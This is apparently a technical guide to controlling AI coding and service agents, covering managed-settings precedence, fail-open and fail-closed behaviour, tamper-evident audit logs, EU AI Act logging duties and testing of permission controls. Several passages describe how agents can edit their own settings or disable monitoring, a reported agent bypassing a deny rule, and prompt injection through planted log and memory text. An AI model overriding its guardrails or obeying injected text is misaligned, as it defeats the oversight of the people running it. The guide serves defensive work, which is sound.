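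By November, OpenAI's instructions for browser and computer controls described policies that Codex processes from top to bottom. More than one policy can apply to the same user. If an administrator marks a policy "Stops after match", Codex skips every policy below it, including the workspace-wide baseline. If the retailer creates a policy that blocks file uploads for contractors, marks it this way and puts it above the baseline, contractors lose every restriction that appears only in the baseline and may have more freedom than employees.

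### How adding a policy can remove a rule

Claude Code can drop rules in a similar way when an organisation uses more than one managed source. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, as of August 2026, ranks the sources as follows:

1. Settings from Anthropic's administration console or from a company's own gateway
2. Settings from device-management software
3. A settings file in a protected system folder
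4. On Windows, a registry entry that the user can edit

By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. It shows no warning about the sources it skips, although its status command lists them.

Suppose the retailer's developers use Claude Code to maintain the refund agent's software. The IT department has put a settings file on every laptop. The file bans reading the folder of exported customer records and disables the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A year later, the security team wants to prevent developers from overwriting shared code history, so it adds one deny rule in the administration console.

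| Rule | Source | File alone | Both sources, default | Both sources, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never read exported customer records | File | In force | Dropped | In force |
| Never bypass permission prompts | File | In force | Dropped | In force |
| Never overwrite shared code history | Console | Not yet written | In force | In force |

The security team accidentally removed two restrictions while trying to add one. The file is still on every laptop, valid and unchanged, so an administrator who opens it will find nothing wrong.

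A few settings still apply because Claude Code reads them from every source that an administrator controls. For example, a lock that limits network access to the organisation's own list of domains applies if any of these sources turns it on. Claude Code does not read ordinary permission rules this way.

From version 2.1.242, an organisation can merge its sources. Claude Code then combines the entries in most lists, applies the strictest value of each lock and takes most other values from the highest-ranked source that sets them. The retailer would have to turn merging on in the console policy, since Claude Code does not let a lower-ranked source opt itself in.

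Merging also carries a risk, because the lists it combines include allow rules and hooks. If the old file on the laptops allows every Python command, that permission takes effect again alongside the console's rules. Anthropic advises merging only when administrators control every source below the highest. Neither accident could happen under the ceiling model, because restrictions from every policy apply and only the owner can grant permissions.

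### Coverage across surfaces

The retailer may need both sources anyway, because neither reaches every place where people can run the agent. Claude Code runs in a terminal, in code editors, in a desktop application and on cloud machines. It also runs the sessions of Cowork, a separate feature of Anthropic's desktop application.

| Where the session runs | Settings from the console | Settings on the user's device |
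|---|---|---|
| A developer's machine | Yes, with a direct Anthropic login | Yes |
| An Anthropic cloud machine | Yes, in supported sessions | No |
| Cowork on the user's machine | No | Yes |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine on the user's computer | No | No |
| Cowork on a remote machine | No | No |

If the retailer puts its rules only on the laptops, they don't apply when a developer starts a cloud session. If it puts them only in the console, they don't apply to Cowork sessions. They also don't apply to sessions that reach Claude through another company's cloud service, because Claude Code does not fetch the console's settings there. The retailer therefore has to write the important rules in both places and either turn on merging or keep the two copies identical.

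An organisation can create one of these gaps by requiring Cowork to run inside a full virtual machine. This isolates Cowork better from the rest of the computer, but the virtual machine does not contain the device's managed settings, so the organisation's permission rules no longer apply. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the agent can reach from inside, because the virtual machine protects the laptop's files but does not stop the agent from sending emails it should not send.

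Claude Code can also ignore a project's shared settings in the cloud. It reads them in an ordinary cloud session with one code repository. If a session on an Anthropic machine has several repositories, Claude Code ignores the permission rules and hooks in all of them. A deny rule in a team's repository can therefore stop applying when someone adds a second repository to the task.

Other products have similar gaps. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, the command-line and desktop versions of its agent, CoCo, read the same policy file, but only the command-line version supports the setting that forces the sandbox on. The desktop version reads the restriction on which accounts people may use but does not enforce it. In Codex on Windows, an organisation's ban on reading certain files covers the file tools but not the programs that a shell command starts.

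An organisation may be able to turn off a surface that its policy does not cover. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart* describes separate permissions for local and cloud work, so an administrator can block new cloud tasks until the cloud rules are ready. Turning off one product does not restrict the others. For example, managed settings for Claude Code have no effect on a developer who calls the same model from a different tool.

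The refund agent itself is easier to cover because the gateway and the payment service apply its limits to every call, wherever the agent runs.

### Fail open and fail closed

A control fails open if the agent carries on without it when it breaks, and fails closed if the agent stops or falls back to a stricter rule. The right choice differs from one setting to another, as these examples show:

| Setting | Fault | What happens | Result |
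|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's list of permitted MCP servers | The whole value is invalid | No server can connect | Closed |
| Claude Code's list of banned MCP servers | The whole value is invalid | Claude Code drops the list with a warning | Open |
| Claude Code's required company login | The value is invalid | Nobody can log in | Closed |
| Claude Code's minimum version | The value is invalid | Claude Code ignores the requirement | Open |
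| CoCo's managed settings file | The file is malformed or unreadable | The application denies actions by default | Closed |

The two server lists have different fallbacks because an empty list of permitted servers still applies the administrator's restriction, only more strictly, while an equally strict response to a broken ban would block every server, including many the administrator never meant to ban. The minimum version fails open so that a typo in a policy cannot stop Claude Code from starting across a whole company. Snowflake's *Managed settings* describes the opposite choice for CoCo, which shows a banner and restricts the user until someone fixes the file.

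A syntax error in a settings file can matter more than an invalid value. In August 2026, if a managed Claude Code settings file had a syntax error, Claude Code reported the error, applied none of the file's settings and went on to the other sources. According to Anthropic's October documentation, unattended runs skip a broken file and continue unless it is a managed file, so the behaviour may have become stricter. Administrators can avoid the problem by checking the file's syntax before deploying it.

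The most serious fault is losing the whole policy. Codex keeps a temporary copy of an organisation's cloud requirements on each machine. According to the June 2026 documentation, Codex continued without those requirements if the copy was missing or out of date and it could not fetch a new one. The developer would then have been subject only to the restrictions on the machine itself.

OpenAI's source code suggests that this description was already out of date. The January note that introduced cloud requirements listed a switch from failing open to failing closed as future work. On February 27, OpenAI (2026) made the switch for the command-line program and planned to extend it. According to OpenAI's comments in an April copy of the code on another developer's site, Codex refuses to load its configuration if it cannot get the requirements for a Business or Enterprise account. It tries up to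 five times within 15 seconds.

So Codex probably fails closed now, at least for those accounts. This is not certain, because the code is older than the documentation and OpenAI could have reversed the change. An organisation that depends on cloud requirements should test this by blocking the connection on a test machine with no stored copy and checking whether Codex starts.

Claude Code also keeps a copy of the console's settings, applies it at startup and replaces it after each successful fetch. To keep sessions from relying on an old copy, an organisation can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`. Claude Code checks every source that an administrator controls for this option, so an administrator can require a refresh through a file on the laptop even if the console's policy doesn't include the option. The same test with a blocked connection will show whether the installed version still starts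 when the refresh fails.

A stored copy is a compromise between the two kinds of failure. In the April code, Codex's copy lasts for 30 minutes. That is long enough to cover a short outage, but a session may start under the old rules up to half an hour after an administrator has tightened them.

Failing closed does little harm for refunds. If the retailer's policy server is down for two hours and the agent normally issues 30 refunds an hour, the outage delays 60 refunds, which staff can pay later. If the gateway failed open, the agent could issue those 60 refunds with only the payment service's limit in place. Order lookups are less dangerous, so the retailer could let them continue under a stored policy, and customers could still ask where their parcels are.

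### Keeping the settings out of the agent's reach

These layers protect nothing if the agent can edit them. An agent that runs shell commands usually has the same rights as the person who started it, so it can write to that person's settings files. Claude Code watches those files and applies most changes to the running session. An agent that added an allow rule could therefore use it in the same task.

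An agent need not be malicious to override its guardrails. If a rule keeps blocking an overeager agent, the agent may treat the rule as an error to fix, like a wrong file path. It may also read too much into a routine instruction. For example, if a developer asks it to speed up a slow test run, it might turn off the monitoring that slows the run down.

The most reliable protection is to keep the policy where the agent's account cannot write. Claude Code's managed file is in a system folder for this reason. However, a developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit it, and so can an agent that gains those rights. Device-management software can restore the file on a schedule, which limits how long a change lasts. Settings from the console are harder to alter because the original is on a server, and a change to the local copy lasts only until the next successful fetch.

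Settings files inside a project need separate treatment because the agent edits that folder as part of its work and the project may come from a stranger. In Claude Code, deny and ask rules in a shared project file apply immediately, while allow rules apply only after the developer has marked the folder as trusted. Since version 2.1.257, a project file also cannot start a session in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

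People can also change the policy by accident. When a developer answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a permanent allow rule in the developer's settings for that project. In one code editor, the developer can instead save the rule to the file that the whole team shares. One developer's decision about one command then applies to everyone, and colleagues may first notice when a prompt they expected does not appear. A team can prevent this by requiring a second person to approve any change to the shared file.

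Millstone and colleagues also hide the policy. Their proxy tells the agent only that a call has failed or is waiting, not which rule was responsible. This makes it harder for an agent, or an attacker who controls its input, to search for gaps in the rules. But the kernel-engine tests showed that agents comply much more often when a refusal comes with an explanation. The retailer can get both benefits by writing the refund agent's explanations itself. For example, "A supervisor has to approve this refund" tells the agent what to do next without revealing the $100 threshold.

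The retailer keeps its policy file in a repository that the refund agent's account can neither read nor write. The finance manager and an engineer must both approve any change, and supervisors cannot approve changes. The gateway loads only approved versions. The customer service team can still lower the $100 threshold for its own agents, because a lower threshold stays within what finance has permitted.

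## Keeping records of actions, decisions and rule changes

The policy repository shows who changed a refund limit, but not which version the gateway was using when it let a particular refund through. An audit log connects the two. Someone who reads it months later should be able to find out:

- what the agent did, with the exact arguments
- under whose authority it acted
- which version of which rule allowed the action
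- who approved it, and what that person saw
- what happened afterwards

The agent program or the gateway has to write the log, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Jing cites industry guidance that recommends writing each entry as the event happens rather than reconstructing it at the end of the task. That way, a program that crashes halfway still leaves a record of what it had done.

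### A record of one refund

The $180 refund for the broken coffee machine produces separate entries for the request, the verdict, the supervisor's decision and the payment. A shared identifier links them, so an auditor can read them together:

| Field | Content | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `issue_refund`, order 70418, 180.00 USD, original card | What the agent requested, including the currency unit |
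| Agent | Refund agent, release 3.2, and the model version that answered | Which software and model made the request |
| Authority | Logged-in customer 5521 and the agent's own payment account | Whose order it was and whose credential paid |
| Inputs | Hashes of the customer's message and the order lookup | What the agent had read |
| Rule | "Ask above $100", policy version 41, 11:04 p.m. | Why the call waited |
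| Reviewer's screen | A copy of the facts displayed | Whether the supervisor had enough information to refuse |
| Decision | Approved by supervisor 12 at 8:10 a.m., for one payment within 30 minutes | Who accepted responsibility, and for what |
| Payment | Payment key, receipt number, 8:11 a.m., policy version 41 | That the approval led to exactly one payment |
| Later events | Confirmation email sent, refunds on the order now $180 | What followed |

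The policy version appears twice because the rules can change overnight. If finance had lowered the upper limit to $150 at 7 a.m., the gateway should have refused the payment despite the approval. The second version number would show whether the gateway had applied the new rule.

Refused and unanswered requests need entries too. If the retailer later finds that the customer's claim was false, it adds an entry and leaves the original ones unchanged.

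### A record of a changed limit

Suppose the retailer starts selling more expensive coffee machines, and finance raises the upper limit from $500 to $600.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Refuse refunds above $600, previously $500 |
| Reason | New product range, with a link to the request |
| Proposed by | Head of customer service |
| Approved by | Finance manager and engineer 4 |
| Versions | 41 to 42, with a hash of each policy file |
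| Effect | More permissive: newly allows refunds above $500 and up to $600, with approval |
| In force at the gateway | 10:00 a.m. |
| In force at the payment service | 10:05 a.m. |
| Review date | 15 January |

The gateway and the payment service both enforce the limit, so the record needs a start time for each. At 10:02 a.m., the gateway would pass an approved $550 refund, but the payment service would refuse it. Without both times, an auditor might mistake the mismatch for a fault.

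The hashes help detect unapproved changes. Jing's system hashes its gate code and policy file and stores the hashes where the agent cannot write. If the retailer's gateway logs the hash of every policy it loads, a hash that matches no approved version shows that someone changed the file outside the approval process. Rules that a developer saves by clicking "don't ask again" need their own entries.

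### What ordinary logs leave out

An operating system's security log records that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a network connection. In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) says that such logs mostly show what happened, and security staff have to work out why. If a log records that Codex deleted a folder, staff cannot tell from it whether a developer had asked for the deletion.

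Codex can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and the network proxy's decisions to allow or block a connection. At OpenAI, when security software on an employee's computer reports something unusual, a separate AI agent examines these logs. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts work and where its settings need adjusting.

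An agent that reads logs is open to prompt injection because the logs contain text from outside. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites attacks in which crafted requests planted misleading entries in a system's monitoring data. The entries led the agents maintaining the system to compromise their own servers. The retailer can let such an agent sort alerts, but should not let it change rules or close a case alone.

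Codex exports its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending monitoring data from many programs to one place. OpenTelemetry records the activity of AI systems as "spans", each describing one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans include times, the component involved and the tool call's identifier. They omit how far the source of a text can be trusted and how many times the agent has used an approval. The retailer can still send its records through OpenTelemetry, but it has to add the fields that connect a payment to a rule and a supervisor.

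Few organisations seem to have records this complete. In October 2026, the security company Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). In it, 70% of respondents said their organisations now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The wording of the question mattered a great deal, as 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, a much vaguer claim than being able to audit every action (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

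The answers are the respondents' own estimates, and nobody tested whether the 49% could trace a particular action. Illumio sells products that restrict which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits if companies worry about this. Pogorelec (2026) reports a similar problem in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, and the figure in that title comes from a survey by Palo Alto Networks, also a security vendor.

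### Auditing what happens between tool calls

Even a complete log of tool calls may not show the cause of a mistake. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a coffee machine but wants to keep the grinder from the same order. The conversation grows long, so the agent program replaces the earlier messages with a summary that doesn't mention the grinder. The agent then refunds both items. The log shows two refunds that the policy allows, but it doesn't include the summary that led to the second one.

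Shah and Kathrotia of Google propose that the agent program write a record whenever information moves between the model's prompt, the stored conversation, long-term memory and the outside world. They call these movements state transfers and identify eight: reading an observation, assembling the prompt, summarising old messages, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, undoing an action and delegating to another agent. A transfer can go wrong in three ways.

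- **Unchecked text gets in.** An agent that reads a planted instruction on one web page can save it to memory and follow it later on another site.
- **A rewrite loses something.** In one test that the paper cites, summarising programs kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. In another, merging memories removed the limits on how far the agent could rely on a claim in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.
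- **An undo is incomplete.** The server that runs the model may keep its working state from steps the agent has abandoned. This altered a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt.

To catch lost constraints, the program extracts the user's constraints before the agent reads any untrusted text. After each summary, a model checks whether every constraint is still there, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The log records the constraints before and after each summary, along with the model's answer. An auditor could then see in the refund agent's log exactly when the grinder was dropped from the summary.

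Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, including a lost constraint, a reused approval and an incomplete undo.

| What the log contained | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
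| State transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with model checks as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans caused so many false alarms because they did not record approvals, which made an approved refund look the same as an unapproved one. The most valuable fields linked each piece of text to its source. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

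The test favours the new format because the researchers chose both the faults and the fields, and every fault occurred at a transfer that their format records. The test shows that standard traces lack information needed to diagnose such faults, but it doesn't measure how common the faults are in working agents.

The fixed checks are fast. Seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to produce, and the record of a summary took 82. Each model check requires an extra model call. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals, then adding the sources of text, and finally summaries and undo operations. Most refund conversations are short, so the first two stages would cover most of what the retailer needs, unless it gives the agent a long-term memory.

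### What to keep and where to keep it

Prompts often explain an action better than anything else in the log, which is why OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex turns on prompt logging. But a customer's message to the refund agent may include an address, a card number or details of a health problem. If the retailer copies every message into a log that dozens of engineers can search, the data can leak from there too.

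Shah and Kathrotia put full text in a separate encrypted or restricted store and keep only its hash and a pointer to it in the log. The retailer can then delete a customer's message when it no longer has a reason to keep it, without changing the log entry. The auditor can no longer read the message but can still see which rule applied and who approved the payment. Identifiers in the log can be keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an unkeyed hash, someone could hash every possible phone number and find the one that matches.

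If an agent refunds a customer because a photo shows a broken coffee machine, the retailer has to keep the original photo for as long as the refund can be disputed, because an auditor cannot judge from a hash what the photo showed. The retailer can crop or blur anything irrelevant, such as a face in the background. It also has to keep source text longer if the agent has saved that text to long-term memory, because nobody can trace a memory to a source that has been deleted.

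Sampling events works badly for audits, although teams often do it when monitoring performance because a tenth of all response times gives a good estimate of the average. If a refund has four entries and the log keeps each independently with a probability of 10%, all four survive in one case out of 10,000. Keeping every entry for a tenth of the conversations avoids incomplete records but still loses the records of about nine in ten disputed refunds.

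Full records need not take much space. Those in Shah and Kathrotia's test averaged 524 bytes each. At that size, if the retailer has 2,000 conversations a day with 50 entries each, it needs about 52 megabytes of storage a day, or 19 gigabytes a year. Full text and images take up most of the space, so the retailer can keep every entry but store the text and images for a limited time. An agent that works through screenshots needs more storage for its records, at hundreds of megabytes or more for a thousand steps.

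A log on the agent's own machine is quick to write and keeps working if the network fails, but it is lost if the machine is lost, and the agent can reach it more easily. Central storage lets an investigator compare the agent's record with those of the payment service and the mail server. The gateway can keep both copies by writing each entry to a protected local file and immediately forwarding it to central storage.

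The retailer also has to decide what happens when the gateway cannot write records. Refunds should stop, because the retailer could not account for them afterwards. Jing's fault tests included a ledger that could not accept new entries. The system failed closed in 87.5% of all the fault tests, so an operator needs to try this fault on the installed system.

### Making alterations visible

Nobody can rely on a log that the agent or an employee can quietly edit. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Jing cites, calls for protection of audit information against unauthorised changes and deletion. The retailer can provide it in four steps:

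1. The gateway writes the log under its own account, which the agent cannot use. The storage accepts new entries but does not let that account change or delete old ones.
2. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, which links them in a hash chain. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry n is:

   hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

3. Every few minutes, the gateway sends the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate system under different administrators.
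4. An auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning and compares the results with the hashes stored elsewhere.

If someone changes $180 to $80 in entry 5,000, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,001. To hide this, the person would have to recalculate the hashes in every later entry, which would then differ from the copies in the other system. Removing the last ten entries is easier to hide because the shortened chain is still valid. Only those copies can reveal the removal, so anything written since the last copy can be deleted without detection.

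Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, which chains log entries together and can publish summary hashes on a public ledger. On simulated workloads, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and attempts to present two versions of the log's history. It added a median of about 48 microseconds per event.

A hash chain protects an entry only after the program writes it. If the agent acts in a way that the gateway does not record, the action will be missing but the chain will still be valid. An attacker can also flood the log with events until it drops some. The chain also preserves any false entries written to it. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line imitating a trusted source defeated a simple check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the program match every result to the call that produced it and ignore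 any statement of origin inside the text.

The best way to find missing entries is to compare the log with another service's records. Each night, the retailer can match the payment service's list of refunds against the agent's log. A refund without a log entry means that the agent, or someone using its credential, acted outside the gateway. An approved entry without a matching refund may mean that the refund failed and a customer is still waiting for it. This comparison finds only actions that another service also records, so it works for payments and emails but much less well for reading data.

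### Entries lost without an attacker

Ordinary software faults can also make a log incomplete. In the 313-case benchmark described earlier, Jing ran one case at a time, and the full versions of the system recorded every stage of every action. Jing then had several processes write to the same log file at once.

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
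| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The tests also produced 12 torn lines, or partly written entries. The fix combined a lock, which lets only one process write at a time, with writing each entry in a single operation and waiting until it reached the disk. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Jing repeated the test five times at each level and lost nothing.

The loss rates will differ on other systems, but a retailer that tested its refund agent with one conversation at a time would miss the same fault until the agent handled many at once. Slower writes would probably be acceptable for refunds, which already wait for a payment service. An agent that logs thousands of small file operations may need a single logging service that accepts entries from every process and writes them in order.

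Lost entries are more dangerous if the controls rely on the log. Jing's system searches the log to check whether someone has already used an approval. If the entry recording its use is missing, the approval could appear unused. The retailer should therefore keep its permanent approval records in a database and use the log only as their history.

A database also avoids slow searches. When Jing's log reached 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds because the program read the whole file. Reading backwards from the end cut this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system with a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two. At 100,000 entries a day, the retailer would reach that size in about half a day.

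Jing's program also skipped damaged lines without warning when it read the log. A separate check has to count these lines, or nobody will know that the log is incomplete. Numbering the entries also helps, because a gap in the sequence shows that an entry is missing.

### Legal duties in the European Union

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system after its release. Article 12 does not specify how to protect the logs from alteration, and for most systems it does not list the fields to record.

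Both providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it, must keep logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, who must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same six-month minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

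None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, now sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

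The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission limit certain requirements for product makers, including those on logging, where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this covers. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data it needs to assess compliance, so a company may have to suspend its normal deletion schedule.

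Banks and other financial institutions that deploy a high-risk system must keep its logs with the records that financial services law already requires, according to the text of Article 26 quoted by Cyberday. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 12 requires logs to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

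The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because paying refunds is not among these uses. That could change if the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that is close to credit assessment. Data-protection law applies to the agent's logs either way. The retailer could reasonably keep the short entries for as long as a refund can be disputed or audited, and delete customers' messages and photos sooner unless a dispute is open.

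## Testing the controls and changing them in a running system

An audit log lets the retailer test a new rule on real requests before it affects any customer. Suppose the retailer runs a second copy of its refund agent for a new shop in Canada, and this copy refuses refunds above $200. After three months without serious losses, finance wants to raise the limit to $500, the same as at home. Refunds above $100 will still need a supervisor's approval.

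### Changing a limit step by step

1. The head of customer service writes down the new rule, the reason for it and the result that would make the retailer reverse it.
2. An engineer compares the two policies, using a solver if the policy language has one, as Cedar does. Only refunds above $200 and up to $500 should change, from "deny" to "ask".
3. The engineer replays past calls from the log through both policies and examines every verdict that changes.
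4. The gateway runs the new policy in log-only mode. It checks live calls against both policies, obeys the old one and records what the new one would have decided.
5. The retailer applies the new policy to a small group of customers.
6. The engineer confirms that the new limit is in force for that group, and again after the full release.
7. The retailer keeps the old policy ready to load and practises going back to it.

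The log holds 10,000 refund requests from the three months. The replay changes these verdicts:

| Old verdict | New verdict | Refunds | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deny | ask | 380 | The amount is between $200 and $500, as intended | Check that supervisors can review about four more requests a day |
| deny | allow | 14 | The engineer accidentally deleted a line that refused refunds on orders more than 90 days old | Stop, restore the line and replay again |
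| ask | deny | 3 | An old release of the refund tool sent amounts as text, which the new rule can't compare with a number | Find out whether any agent still uses that release |
| any | none | 45 | The log has no order date | Get the dates from the order service and replay these calls |

The smallest counts matter most here because a single unexpected "allow" is enough to stop the edit, while the 380 changes are its purpose. A solver would also have found the deleted line, but many policy formats don't have one.

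A replay can't predict how people will respond to the new limit. For example, customers may ask for larger refunds once they learn that the shop grants them. If a rule depends on earlier calls, the engineer has to replay whole sessions in their original order.

Log-only mode tests the policy on current requests and data. Over two weeks, it might flag 60 refunds that the new policy would send to a supervisor. Supervisors can judge copies of these requests with the payment disabled. If they would refuse 3 of the 60, the change looks reasonable, but if they would refuse 20, the retailer should find out why the agent proposes so many bad refunds before raising the limit. When a stricter rule addresses a current danger, it is better to enforce it at once and accept some false denials, because the danger would continue while the retailer collected data in log-only mode.

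The retailer should choose the size of the small group based on how many decisions will change in it. With 5% of customers in the group, only about six refunds a month would fall between $200 and $500, compared with about 63 at 50%. Assigning customers rather than individual calls to the group gives each customer the same limit throughout.

The order of the edits also matters, because the gateway and the payment service both enforce the limit. When raising the limit, the retailer should change the payment service first, or supervisors will approve $350 refunds that the payment service then refuses. When lowering it, the retailer should change the gateway first.

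Reloading the old policy stops new refunds above $200 but doesn't recover money already paid, so the retailer should also cap the total paid under the new limit during the trial.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Test on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes | Run the same tasks with and without the controls |
| False denials | The share of harmless actions that the controls block | Send refunds that supervisors have already judged correct |
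| Misses | The share of dangerous actions that the controls let through | Send refunds to strangers' cards and refunds above the limit |
| Behaviour in a failure | Whether the agent stops or carries on when a control breaks | Disconnect the policy server, fill the log's disk and load a malformed policy |
| Open privilege | The share of unneeded actions that the controls would allow | During a delivery question, propose a refund |

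A control's miss rate and false denial rate are only informative together, because a control can avoid all misses by blocking everything or all false denials by allowing everything. Task completion needs its own test because one early false denial can make the rest of a task impossible.

### Permissions that a test run never uses

An agent can behave perfectly in every test and still hold dangerous permissions, because a test run includes only the calls the agent makes. If the model ignores a planted instruction, the controls never receive the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether they would have blocked it. A different model or a more persuasive attack may later lead to that call.

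Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured this open privilege directly. They built their tests from the 97 legitimate tasks in AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks from the Progent study. In one task, a landlord's notice announces a higher rent, and the user asks the agent to adjust the payment. The method works as follows:

1. Take the benchmark's own solution, which is to read the notice, list the scheduled payments and raise payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200.
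2. At the start, and again after each step, generate other calls that the agent could make. Some use a tool the task doesn't need. Others have the wrong file, the wrong amount or an attacker's account number.
3. Label each call as needed, permitted or unneeded, using fixed rules and the benchmark's own grading data.
4. Submit each call to the control and record the verdict. The agent itself never runs.
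5. Weight each unneeded call by the harm it could do. An unneeded read counts 1, while an irreversible action that involves money or another person counts 27.

The main score, over-privilege leakage, is:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls

A second score is the share of needed calls that the control allows. The researchers ran 10,471 tests on five controls: Progent, auto mode, Permission Assistant, CaMeL and AC4A. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict the user's decision on each call, CaMeL tracks where each argument came from, and AC4A writes an access policy for each task. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions.

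| Control | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without the control | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

For comparison, a list that permitted the right tools for each task but ignored their arguments had a leakage of 35.5%. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of privilege open, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent, so an operator can't infer task completion from the amount of open privilege, or the reverse. Narrowing the policy during a task also reduced Progent's leakage, which rose to about 16% when its first policy was frozen.

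The first four controls can't be ranked from these results because their confidence intervals overlap. Auto mode is clearly higher, but it is part of a coding agent, and these tasks involve bank transfers and travel bookings. The researchers also submitted auto mode's test calls without the earlier steps of the task, and could score only the calls that Claude Code agreed to attempt. AgentDojo's grading confirmed 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' own rules.

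The benchmark's standard attack already failed against Sharma and colleagues' agent without any control, so they couldn't test whether lower leakage stops more attacks. A perfect score on that attack would not have been evidence that the controls worked. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend evaluating both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible.

The retailer can apply the method on a small scale. An engineer lists the calls that each kind of conversation needs, then sends the gateway similar but unneeded calls, such as a lookup of another customer's order or a refund larger than the price.

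### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the retailer sends 60 dangerous calls to its controls, and they block every one. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

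The retailer can claim a miss rate below about 5%, and no better. With no misses, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Independent cases, no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss among the 60 would raise the first figure to about 8%.

Independent test cases are hard to get. Suppose the 60 cases are ten rewordings each of six attacks, and a control that stops one wording always stops the other nine. The retailer then has only six independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 39%. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in their own data, where one policy usually decides every test from a given task. A single error in that policy affects many tests, and using more than about a quarter of the tests barely changed the scores. They therefore calculated their confidence intervals from the 97 tasks instead of the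 10,471 tests.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample. An attacker who studies the controls will look for cases the retailer did not include.

### Accepted is not the same as in force

A program can save a rule and never apply it. A user of Cursor's command-line agent reported this fault in a 2026 bug report, *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*. Each time the user chose to allow a tool permanently, the program added an entry to the settings file but ignored it and asked again at the next call. The repeated prompts made the fault obvious, but the same fault in a list of deny rules would produce no prompts or errors.

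A rule can also work correctly on the wrong target. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a project with its code in one repository and its training material in another. A single dot made a deny rule protect the wrong repository. Bell Main found out because the agent reported, more than once, bypassing the rule.

The vendor's own status checks are the quickest place to start. In Claude Code, Anthropic documents three:

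- `/status` names the source of the managed settings in use. If the line is missing, Claude Code found no usable policy. If it names another source, a higher-ranked policy has replaced the one the administrator deployed.
- `claude doctor` lists the entries that Claude Code dropped as invalid, with the source and field of each.
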